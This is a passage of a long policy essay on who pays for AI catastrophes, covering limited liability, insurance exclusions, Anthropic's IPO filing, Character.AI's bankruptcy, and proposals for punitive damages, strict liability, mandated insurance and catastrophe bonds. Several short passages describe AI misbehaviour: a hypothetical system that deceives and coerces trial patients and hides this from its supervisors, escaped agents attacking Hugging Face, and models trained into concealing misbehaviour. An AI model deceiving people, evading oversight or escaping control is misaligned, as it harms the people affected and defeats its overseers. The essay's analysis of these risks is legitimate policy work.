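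His evidence that companies neglect tail risks is suggestive at best. He cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. All of that could also happen if companies feared bankruptcy too little, so it doesn't show that the race matters more.

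Anthropic's filing supports his view more directly. Mowshowitz says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. It also warns that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Friedman accepts that the race matters as well, and quotes Musk as saying he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him.

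Limited liability probably has little effect on a large developer's leader when deciding about accidents the company could survive. It could have a large effect on decisions about a catastrophe, but only if the leader considers financial losses at all when the alternative is losing the race to rival developers.

### What insurance covers now

No AI company seems able to buy anywhere near the $20 billion of insurance in Trout's test. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for new risks from AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). That is 1.5 percent of $20 billion, and Semafor notes that people disputed the $300 million figure.

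AI companies also have ordinary business insurance, which may cover a faulty product, a physical injury or a data breach. Most of these policies don't mention AI. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is unclear, so Trout expects the policies to cover most of the small losses seen so far. But he thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are some of the most likely routes to an AI catastrophe.

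Insurers also limit what they pay for a single mistake. If a company has a limit of $5 million per claim and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. A single error could cause an AI disaster with millions of victims.

Since 2025, insurers have been excluding AI from these policies too. The organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers introduced an exclusion for generative AI, which took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers applied for AI exclusions that year, and state regulators approved over 80 percent of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers that have permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG, for example, has no current plans to use its exclusion.

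Thousands of companies now rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could produce thousands of insurance claims at once. House fires are easier to insure because most houses don't burn down on the same day. Insurers also can't easily check how carefully a company uses AI. Some specialist insurers offer explicit AI cover, but CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Developers have also protected themselves through contracts. With some exceptions, such as copyright claims, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A hospital that paid $2 million in that time could recover no more than $2 million if the model gave dangerous advice. The cap gives developers much less protection against the public, because people who never signed the contract, such as the hospital's patients, could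 still sue OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy cover from other insurers. But CSIS points out that it mostly moves the company's own money from one account to another. A captive is a hedge only to the extent that it passes some of the loss to outsiders.

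The weakness of this insurance is evidence against the idea that AI companies are careless because someone else will pay. A developer with $300 million of cover has to pay most of a $5 billion claim itself. But as insurers withdraw, few have a reason to inspect a developer's safety work. Limited liability is free and applies whether or not a developer has insurance.

### What Anthropic told investors

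A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe what could go wrong. In its filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover the harm from a severe incident. Its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

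These warnings suggest that Anthropic's leaders don't overestimate what corporate insurance would do in a catastrophe. But they are weak evidence of what the leaders privately believe, since lawyers include every plausible danger as a small legal hedge against shareholders complaining later that nobody warned them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors.

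*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and that its insurance did not cover the full amount. The settlement comes to little more than 1 percent of the cash Anthropic had before its share sale, so the company can treat a bill of that size as an ordinary business expense.

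Sellers also reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without an upper limit. These could lead to more claims after a disaster, when the company was least able to pay. Directors' and officers' insurance is also getting more expensive, but this does little to expose the leaders themselves because companies normally pay the premiums. Leaders would be affected only if the cover shrank or insurers refused to sell it.

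According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters and no right to any profits. An independent trust limits their control because it can appoint a majority of the board. But the founders' votes no longer depend directly on how much of their own money is in the company, so a founder who sold ordinary shares would have less to lose from a disaster while keeping a say in decisions that could cause one.

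### Character.AI's bankruptcy

An AI developer's value can disappear quickly. Investors once valued Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, at more than $1 billion. Families sued it over harm to children, including the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to his relationship with one of its chatbots. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

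Earlier that year, Character.ai had settled several lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). The parties did not announce how much the families would get. Other private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators remain, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

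In December a newly formed company won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney offered another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain Character.AI legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A Delaware court still has to approve both deals at a hearing on December 7 and 8 (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

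The known figures give only a rough idea of what the remaining claimants will recover. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the company estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. The two bids include $44.7 million in cash if Disney pays entirely in cash. That would cover between 45 and 89 percent of the liabilities, and any other assets the company has would add to the amount available. But bankruptcy lawyers and any secured lenders get paid first, and the liability estimate may be too low if it leaves out claims that courts haven't decided. Families with unpaid settlements or pending lawsuits would normally share what is left with other ordinary creditors.

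That sum could shrink further if the sale of users' chats is blocked to protect their privacy. Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale of the chats, which include those from about 2.1 million children's accounts. Blocking the sale might be right, but the chats are one of the few things the company has to sell.

Google paid Character.AI a $2.7 billion licence fee for its technology in 2024, two years before the bankruptcy, according to AiSeek. When Character.AI went bankrupt, it put its total assets at no more than $100 million, so almost all of that money had gone to investors, staff or running costs. Claimants can't normally recover money that a company paid out lawfully while it was still solvent.

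The case doesn't show that the prospect of bankruptcy made Character.AI careless, and the company may have failed for reasons unrelated to the lawsuits. It was also much smaller than a frontier developer. But it may not be able to pay even for this harm, which was far smaller than the harm a catastrophe would cause.

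## Proposals to change who pays for AI harm

American courts can already make an AI developer pay for the harm it causes, but usually only if the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Courts generally treat ignoring an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare, so a developer would struggle to defend skipping a safety test that all its rivals run.

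Lawyers disagree about what happens when no known precaution would have prevented the accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that courts ask whether a driver who hit someone was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects them to treat AI the same way, examining a developer's precautions but not its decision to build the system. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can also find that decision negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has held that a company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour, and he thinks that defence would invite punitive damages.

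Even if Ramakrishnan is right, victims can collect only what the company can pay. Weil's proposal is meant to get around that limit.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

A dangerous system might cause a smaller accident before a catastrophe, and the accident's victims could sue while the company could still pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that the court then add punitive damages for the larger disaster the company risked.

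In his example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment fails, the system deceives and coerces people, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient receives another $20 million.

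At present, a company with $20 billion would expect to lose $40 million from the same catastrophe, or 0.2 percent of its assets. Under Weil's rule, it would pay $2 billion, fifty times as much, if the smaller accident were certain to happen. If the accident had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the company would pay $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created.

Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that can correct for this. It compares each victim's loss with the total payable harm that the company should have expected, so a rarer accident leads to a larger bill. The correction disappears if the jury uses the harm that actually occurred, as the same post also suggests. With the correction, the drug-trial example works out as follows:

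| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive bill if it happens | What a company with $20 billion expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $200 billion | $0.2 billion |

In the last row, the company can't pay the bill, so the judgment-proof problem returns. The proposal therefore works well only if dangerous systems usually cause a small accident first.

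Weil accepts this, and told Filan that companies might never have to pay anything, as long as they expected a warning accident and took care to avoid it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents looks like the sort of accident he means. But companies may not keep getting such warnings. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, argues that current models misbehave openly because of how companies train them, and that training against detected misbehaviour mostly produces models that hide it better.

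A company might also prevent the warnings on purpose while leaving the catastrophic risk in place. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger and proposes weighting each victim's share of the punitive damages by how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the chance of catastrophe. The weight is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent.

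Suppose the system that deceived the patients also makes arithmetic mistakes that cost other customers $10 million. Better arithmetic would do little to stop an AI from deceiving people, so the customers might get a weight of 0.2 and the patients a weight of 1. The patients would then receive five-sixths of the $2 billion, and the customers one-sixth. This gives lawyers the strongest reason to pursue the accidents that reveal most about the larger danger.

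The total matters more to the company than how the victims share it. If the company prevented only the patients' injuries, the customers could still claim the whole $2 billion. To reduce the total, the company would have to make the catastrophe less likely or prevent every accident that could lead to a lawsuit. Weil's weighting can't help in the second case, because nobody would have grounds to sue.

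Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil expects each side to bring experts, and says random errors would do little damage as long as juries didn't consistently estimate too high or too low. The jury would ask what risk a reasonable developer should have estimated when it released the model. It could draw on tests of whether the model was able to cause a catastrophe and how likely it was to do so. Weil adds that regulators have to make similar estimates earlier, without evidence from an accident.

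The errors could be enormous, though. A jury that put the risk at 0.02 percent would award $200 million in the drug-trial case, while one that put it at 2 percent would award $20 billion. Damages for extinction risk are even harder to set. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes eight billion lives worth $80 quadrillion, so a company would owe $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. For a chance of one in 100,000 it would owe $800 billion, probably more than any AI company could pay. Existing law, by contrast, might value a quick and painless extinction at nothing, because almost every state compensates surviving relatives for a death but not the dead person for losing their life. Weil doubts that courts would rule that way.

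The legal barriers are more immediate. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The Supreme Court has held that due process rarely allows punitive damages to be ten or more times the ordinary damages, but Weil's patients would get 200 times the ordinary amount. In 1993 the Court did uphold a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But in 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit.

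Weil thinks courts are unlikely to change these rules as he proposes. A statute might succeed, since it would give companies fair warning, but he concedes that when legislatures change liability law, they almost always make suing harder.

### Paying without proof of carelessness

Strict liability would be a smaller legal change. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a template for state legislatures. The act would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can be added up over twelve months, so a hundred separate deaths caused by one company's chatbots could count, as could a hundred deaths from a single engineered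 virus.

A developer would be liable even if it took reasonable care, the model acted on its own, or users had agreed to a limit on damages. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers could then divide the cost. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Businesses that only use a model would owe nothing under the act, so a developer couldn't license a model to a small company for risky work and leave that company with the liability, as large oil companies can when they sell old wells.

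The bill doesn't require developers to buy insurance. Read literally, it might even prevent them from doing so, because it cancels any contract that makes an outsider cover a frontier developer's liability under the act, as an insurance policy does. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents the clause as protection for small businesses, so a court might exempt insurers. Legislators could also clarify this by adding a sentence to the bill.

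Strict liability doesn't remove limited liability, so the bill would improve Anthropic's incentives mainly for disasters that cost between $1 billion and about $250 billion, the most the company could pay.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is worse than negligence for larger disasters because, as in Shavell's theory, a company could still save itself under negligence by taking care. He adds that this gives the company's lawyers an argument for caution that they would lose under strict liability.

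He also worries about losing useful technology. An AI that finds software flaws can help criminals break into computers, but it may help defenders even more. A strictly liable developer would have to pay for the break-ins but couldn't charge everyone who benefited from better security, so it might withhold a model that did more good than harm. Weil replies that governments can reward such benefits with grants and prizes while still making companies pay for harm. He also thinks strict liability would encourage companies to invent new safety methods, whereas negligence would require only established ones.

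The institute's bill avoids part of Ramakrishnan's objection because harm below its thresholds would stay under existing law. The thresholds may not exclude all ordinary harm, since a year of ordinary cyberattacks could add up to $1 billion. His objection about insolvency is harder to answer, because strict liability would need another policy alongside it to deal with disasters that no company could pay for.

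Liability of either kind may also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Internal warnings help victims' lawyers show that a company knew about a risk, and juries tend to award more against companies that knew. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone gets hurt. Weil doubts that a regulator can write rules for making AI safe when nobody yet knows how. But he doesn't oppose every rule, and a law could require testing while still letting victims sue.

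### Europe's half-step

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also drafted a bill that would apply ordinary product-liability rules to frontier models, because American courts are unsure whether a model counts as a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software and AI systems as products and makes companies strictly liable for defective products. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date.

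Victims will still have to prove that the AI was defective, but courts will be able to order companies to hand over evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the AI was defective if that seems likely. The directive also removes a legal hedge. The 1985 version let a country cap, at €70 million or more, what a manufacturer owed for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect.

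Many losses from a catastrophe would still fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property and data, but businesses can't use it to claim for their own losses. A developer can also usually escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which could help companies whose models do things nobody understands.

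The EU has dropped a second proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive. It would have helped victims of careless developers by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's carelessness had caused an AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's own law.

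### Shielding developers

Some American legislators want to reduce developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would protect a developer from claims over "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

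The shield would apply to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). These thresholds are close to the ones in the Future of Life Institute's bill. An accident that killed 100 people would make a developer automatically liable under the Institute's bill but could leave it owing nothing under the Illinois bill. The shield would also create a strange incentive, because a careless developer could owe damages for an accident that killed 99 people but not for one that killed 100.

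OpenAI backs the bill. Anthropic opposes it, and Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic official calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." OpenAI's support suggests that it takes the threat of large claims seriously, though disliking a cost doesn't necessarily make a company more careful. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that the policy director of the Secure AI project gave the bill a slim chance of passing.

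Illinois later enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires large developers to pay for independent safety audits every year from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its sponsors accepted amendments, some at Anthropic's request. The amended text creates no new civil liability, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, but the audits could still help victims by producing evidence of what a developer knew.

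The US House voted in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters such as the legal scholar Kevin Frazier feared that conflicting state rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers (Weil 2025, *The Case for AI Liability*). A memo on the Senate Commerce Committee website warned that the ban would block even wrongful-death cases, because the Supreme Court treats civil liability as a form of regulation. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That June, Senator Cynthia Lummis had introduced a narrower bill to shield developers from liability when their AI leads doctors, lawyers and other professionals into mistakes, if the developers published certain information about their models.

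The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. The bill makes an exception for general laws, according to the Canary Institute's post, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive, but a new state law imposing strict liability only on frontier AI might not. The bill would also give a legal hedge to the organisations that check the largest developers' safety, because they would have broad immunity except for wilful misconduct, as PolicyRisk (2026) reports.

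### Making leaders pay

Strict liability and Weil's punitive damages both make the company pay. Only personal liability puts at risk the money that a leader has already taken out of the company.

American directors and officers already have a duty to watch for serious dangers at their company. Shareholders who sue over a breach usually have to prove bad faith, and insurance often pays if they win. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued its directors for neglecting safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

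Victims can also sue a leader who personally took part in a careless decision. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, has sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test the model. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed.

The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill might go much further and make a hands-on chief executive owe the full cost of a catastrophe. Its definition of a developer includes any person who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the training or release of models, and lawyers normally use "person" to cover both companies and human beings. But the institute's summary mentions only companies, and a court might apply the clause only to parent companies, such as SpaceX if its managers directed xAI's work.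 The bill also wouldn't stop a developer from paying its chief executive's share, because it cancels only promises by outsiders.

Criminal penalties are harder to pass on. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, an amount Anthropic earned in under 90 minutes during the third quarter of 2026. Wilful violations would also be crimes, which the Canary Institute calls a first for a frontier AI bill. Prosecutors can normally charge executives who take part in an offence as well as the company. But this offence would apply only to people who defied an order, so a leader who carelessly released a dangerous model before any order was issued would not be guilty of it.

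Under British rules in force since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Neither the bank nor an insurer is allowed to pay the fine. A manager can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail, if they knew of that risk and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Banks must also hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for several years, and can reclaim bonuses after misconduct or a serious failure of risk management.

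Regulators have used the fines sparingly. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. TSB later paid £48.65 million in fines, and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, paid £81,620. A fine the size of Abarca's would not deter an AI founder, but losing the right to run the company might.

Deferred pay would probably be easier to apply to AI companies, because most of a founder's wealth starts out as company shares. A law could make leaders keep their shares for ten years after releasing a model and forfeit some of them if the model caused serious harm. The company could cancel the shares without having to recover money from the leader. American listed companies, which now include Anthropic, must already recover executives' bonuses if they were based on incorrect accounts, but a dangerous model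 doesn't trigger that rule.

The New England banks give some reason to think that personal liability would make leaders more careful, but they also show how a leader could escape it. Elijah Drew's creditors couldn't touch his wife's inheritance, and an AI leader could likewise move money to relatives or a trust before anything went wrong. Personal liability might also drive away cautious people and leave the job to those who thought an accident impossible.

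Even a perfectly enforced law couldn't take away the protection a bunker gives. A court could order a leader to sell a bunker to pay the victims of an ordinary accident, but the bunker matters most when public order has collapsed and the courts have closed. The law could come closest by applying Weil's idea to leaders personally and making them pay damages for near misses while the courts still worked, though a rich enough leader could pay and keep the bunker.

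## Proposals to require or pool insurance

Several of the most detailed proposals on AI risk would require developers to buy insurance or insure one another. It seems odd to use insurance to make developers careful, since insurance is the classic source of moral hazard.

### When cover makes companies safer

Trout argues that the effect of insurance depends on how careful a company would be without it. If the company already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make it less careful. But it may take too little care because it could not pay for a disaster, because rivals would copy its safety research, or because its founders are overconfident. Insurance weakens the company's incentive to take care, and a larger policy weakens it more. But the insurer has money at stake, so it may inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour, make the company bear part of any loss, and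 refuse to cover anyone who ignores its rules. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's measures outweigh the company's weaker incentive.

Insurance can either reduce harm or increase it. In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent releases did little good and sometimes made pollution worse, but cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm. He expects insurers to try hardest to reduce risk when they have a few large customers, because checking thousands of small ones costs too much. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

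An insurer can also cut its losses by helping a customer hide evidence of carelessness, which prevents no harm. Trout considers this the worst way for the idea to fail. Strict liability makes this less tempting, because the customer then gains little by hiding carelessness.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could profit if lawmakers took up these ideas. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he finished the research before joining the company and that the company did not fund it.

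### The nuclear precedent

Most of these proposals borrow from the way the United States insures nuclear power plants. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, partly because utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance. Plant owners must now carry $500 million of private insurance. They buy it from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that treats the $500 million as a lifetime limit for each site.

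If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute, whoever caused it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum at $158 million for each of 95 reactors, which brings the total to $15.5 billion. A possible 5 percent surcharge would raise it to about $16.3 billion, which is probably why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes a pool of more than $16 billion. The act also caps what operators owe, so they have nothing more to lose from an accident that exceeds the pool.

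No accident has come close to testing this. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in liability claims and legal costs, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. That was within the plant's own cover of $140 million, so the other operators paid nothing.

The insurers' safety work has a longer record. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those that score badly. Its scores broadly agree with the federal regulator's. Insurers also judged the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation, while an official report had estimated one every 20,000. Trout reports that later accident data came closer to the insurers' figure.

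The Three Mile Island plant was insured when it melted down in 1979, and since 1975 the law had also made operators pay for one another's accidents. Operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, only after the meltdown. They also founded a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, which covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. When its warnings about one plant were ignored, the institute took them to the owner's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90 percent. Insurers deserve some of the credit, but so do federal regulators and the fright the meltdown gave the whole industry.

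AI developers might not get a scare that they survive. They are also racing one another, which electricity companies were not, and there are far fewer of them. If five developers each made the nuclear contribution of $158 million, they would raise less than $1 billion. Reddy, writing on Substack, adds that harm is easy to trace to a broken reactor. It would be much harder to prove that a model's answers led, through several people and steps, to a biological attack.

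Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would still give frontier developers similar rules. The developer alone would be strictly liable for a catastrophe, and the law would cap its liability at more than it could pay. He argues that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make companies do less with AI rather than take more care. That may be true of precautions that make an accident less likely. But a developer with a $200 billion cap, like the insolvent companies in Shavell's model, would save nothing by reducing the harm from $2 trillion to $1 trillion.

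### A narrow mandate

Trout's later proposal would apply only to the few frontier developers, and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer. The policy would have to cover biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies exclude.

Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that makes many companies buy about $100 million of cover and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would then sell small policies and learn the risks from claims as they came in. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through captives, which are in-house insurers. Trout would ban captives because they are not independent enough to restrain their parent companies and do nothing to help rivals cooperate on safety.

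Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. He expects most to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. He would prefer developers to form their own mutual insurer, which could borrow their engineers and would return any surplus to its members. If developers won't do this, the government could make insurers set up a pool like the one for nuclear insurance.

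The premium would be too small to slow a large developer down. At 10% of a $2 billion policy, it would be $200 million a year, little more than Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. A 25% discount for safer practices would save $50 million a year, which might not justify even a short delay to an important model. The policy would also do almost nothing about insolvency in a $200 billion disaster, and it would cover a loss that a rich developer could have paid itself. The insurer would need to leave a large part of each claim with the developer to avoid making it less careful.

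So the mandate would restrain developers mainly by letting insurers refuse cover, without which a developer could not legally operate. That could work even on overconfident founders, because the decision would not depend on their own estimate of the risk. In a mutual, though, the developer and its rivals would own the insurer that had to refuse cover. They might be lenient with one another so that they could all keep racing, or set rules that kept newcomers out. Trout notes that existing law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but would not let a mutual exclude companies arbitrarily.

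### Making rivals pay

Friedman would go further and make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. He bases this on the state funds that American insurers pay into when one of them fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was.

Suppose five developers could each pay $200 billion, and one has a system with a 1 percent chance of causing $600 billion of harm. At present, that developer expects to pay $2 billion, although the expected harm is $6 billion. Under Friedman's rule, its four rivals would owe the remaining $400 billion. If they split it equally, each would expect to lose $1 billion because of a system it did not build. Halving the risk would then save the industry $3 billion on average, instead of the $1 billion it would save now, and this would match the saving to society.

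The developer with the dangerous system would still save only $1 billion by halving the risk, because its rivals would get the other $2 billion in savings. The rivals would have to persuade, pay or threaten it to reduce the risk. Friedman expects the developers to agree on safety standards and outside audits, and to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. He notes that large American law firms compete fiercely but still insure one another through mutuals. He would also exempt such safety agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

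The nuclear industry's history is discouraging. Operators had been liable for one another's accidents for four years before Three Mile Island, but this did not make them police each other. Trout thinks that took both a disaster and premiums paid in advance. AI developers might respond sooner because each would have far more to lose than a nuclear operator, but they have more secrets to hide from their rivals.

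Friedman suggests basing each company's share on its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. These are easy to check but measure size better than safety, so a developer that improved its safeguards might owe as much as before. To limit moral hazard, he would make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals pay. He would consider exceptions, for example to save a company close to a safety breakthrough, but a careless developer would have every reason to claim it was close to one.

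Of the schemes that rely on private money, this one does the most to address insolvency, but even the whole industry could not pay for a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic. The rule would also have no effect unless courts found the first developer liable.

### Selling the risk to investors

Financial markets have far more money than insurers do, and investors already take on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by buying catastrophe bonds. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high rate of interest. They would get their money back when the bond ended unless a catastrophe had happened, in which case some or all of it would go towards the damage. The money would still be available if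 the developer went bankrupt, because the separate company would hold it from the start.

The bond's terms have to define a catastrophe in advance. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might not match the real harm. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that the event would lock up the money and a court would later decide whether to release it.

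Reti and Weil guess that investors in the bonds would lose an average of 2 percent of their money each year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want another four to six times that amount on top, for a total interest rate of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 2.5 percent of the cost of a $200 billion disaster.

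Developers would pay a lower rate if they scored well on an independent index of safety practices. But on a $100 million bond, a fall in the rate from 14 to 10 percent saves only $4 million a year. The rate might be more useful as a public warning. If investors suddenly demanded 30 percent, or refused to buy, regulators and the public would learn that people with money at stake were worried.

The warning would be hard to interpret, though. A rate of 14 percent could mean an expected loss of 2 percent or of 2.8 percent, depending on how much investors wanted to be paid for taking the risk. They might want more simply because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares. The rate would reveal almost nothing about the risk of extinction, since investors have no reason to charge for a disaster after which nobody could spend money. The bond is also a hedge for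 the developer, so it could make the developer less careful if the interest rate did not closely follow the developer's safety practices.

### The state as the last insurer

Nobody could pay compensation after human extinction, but a government could charge developers for the risk beforehand. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run. The fee would rise with the computing power used and the estimated danger, and in return the government would cover the developer's liability.

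The government would set the fee by regularly surveying independent experts and the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian truth serum, a method in which each person gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. People earn more if their own estimate is more common than the group predicted. In theory, they earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. The government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee.

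This scheme would replace an overconfident leader's estimate of the risk with an outside one, and it would not matter whether the developer could pay after a disaster. But the outside estimate has to be roughly right, because the developer would no longer owe anything for the harm. For a $16 trillion disaster, the fee would be $16 billion if the estimated chance were 0.1 percent, but only $1.6 billion if it were 0.01 percent.

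Including extinction could make the fee absurdly high. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5 percent. At the value American agencies place on a life, the expected cost would be $4 quadrillion. Divided among a thousand training runs, the fee would still be $4 trillion each, which would amount to a ban. A government that wanted the industry to continue would have to reject the experts' median estimate or value human survival much less.

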